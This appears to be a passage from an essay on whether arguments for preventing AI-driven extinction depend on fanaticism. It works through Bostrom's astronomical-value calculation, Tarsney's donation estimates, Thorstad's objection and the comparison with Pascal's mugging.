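Tiny probabilities enter the debate when we consider what a single donor or researcher can do, because each can change the risk from AI only minutely. A government might be able to reduce it by a noticeable amount.

Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2013. He argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of saving a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, and a hundred times a million lives is 10⁸. For the claim to hold, the future must contain at least 10¹⁶ lives:

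10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

Bostrom's calculation assumes 10^16 future lives, which is how many there would be if a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years and each lived for a century. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 80. Almost all the value in the calculation comes from people who don't exist yet.

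The more a donor's money reduces the risk of extinction, the less her case for giving it depends on those future people. Tarsney compares giving $3,500 to a health charity, which would save about one life, with spending it on preventing extinction. The table shows two estimates he cites for the second option. The optimistic one is that $100 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point. The cautious one, which concerns biotechnology rather than AI, implies that $250 billion would cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

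| | Optimistic estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | 3.5 in 10 billion | 1.4 in 10 trillion |
| Expected lives saved, counting people alive today | 2.8 | 0.001 |
| Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁷ future people | 35 million | 14,000 |

Under the optimistic estimate, preventing extinction is better than saving one life even if future people don't count, but under the cautious estimate, it is better only if the future contains more than about 7 trillion lives.

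The philosopher David Thorstad has stressed that a long future is far from certain. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about ten more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 100 billion future lives, and Bostrom's reduction in risk would save about 1,000 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. High estimates of extinction risk can therefore weaken the argument from the distant future, unless the danger is temporary.

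Tarsney replies that the danger may well pass. Humanity might become wiser or settle other planets, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of a future with 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10¹³ lives in expectation, which brings the value of Bostrom's reduction in risk back up to 100,000 lives.

This reply can also be made with much larger numbers. Bostrom also described a future in which digital minds live the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of such a future adds 10³⁴ lives to the expected value of survival. A proponent can answer every doubt about whether the future will be good by proposing a larger possible future, much as the mugger answered Pascal's doubts by promising more.

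Tarsney thinks a donor can favor preventing extinction without accepting that reasoning, because on the optimistic estimate her donation probably passes his test of stochastic dominance. It fails on the cautious estimate, but he adds that it would pass if she gave an estimate as optimistic as the first even a 1% chance of being right. The case for donating then depends less on astronomical numbers and more on a rough guess about what the money can do.

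### Which versions need fanaticism

The case for public spending against a 5% risk doesn't depend on fanaticism. It includes only benefits to people alive today, and it fails if the risk is low enough or the spending reduces it too little. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million can accept it.

A donor who relies on the optimistic estimate and counts only people alive today doesn't need fanaticism either, since the stakes are fixed at eight billion lives. She does have to give a very small change in probability its full weight, as voters do when they think about the effect of one vote. About 29 million such donations would cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, though a person might refuse to count the change of 3.5 in 10 billion from a single donation.

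Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives also assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that their value doesn't level off as they become more numerous, and that such a long future is reasonably likely. These assumptions are contested, but someone can accept all of them and still refuse gambles with even smaller chances of even larger prizes.

People have to accept fanaticism if they argue that preventing extinction should come first, however small the chance of making a difference, because the future might always be larger. Doctorow's comparison with Pascal is fair to that argument, but not to Bengio if he wants precautions because he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%.
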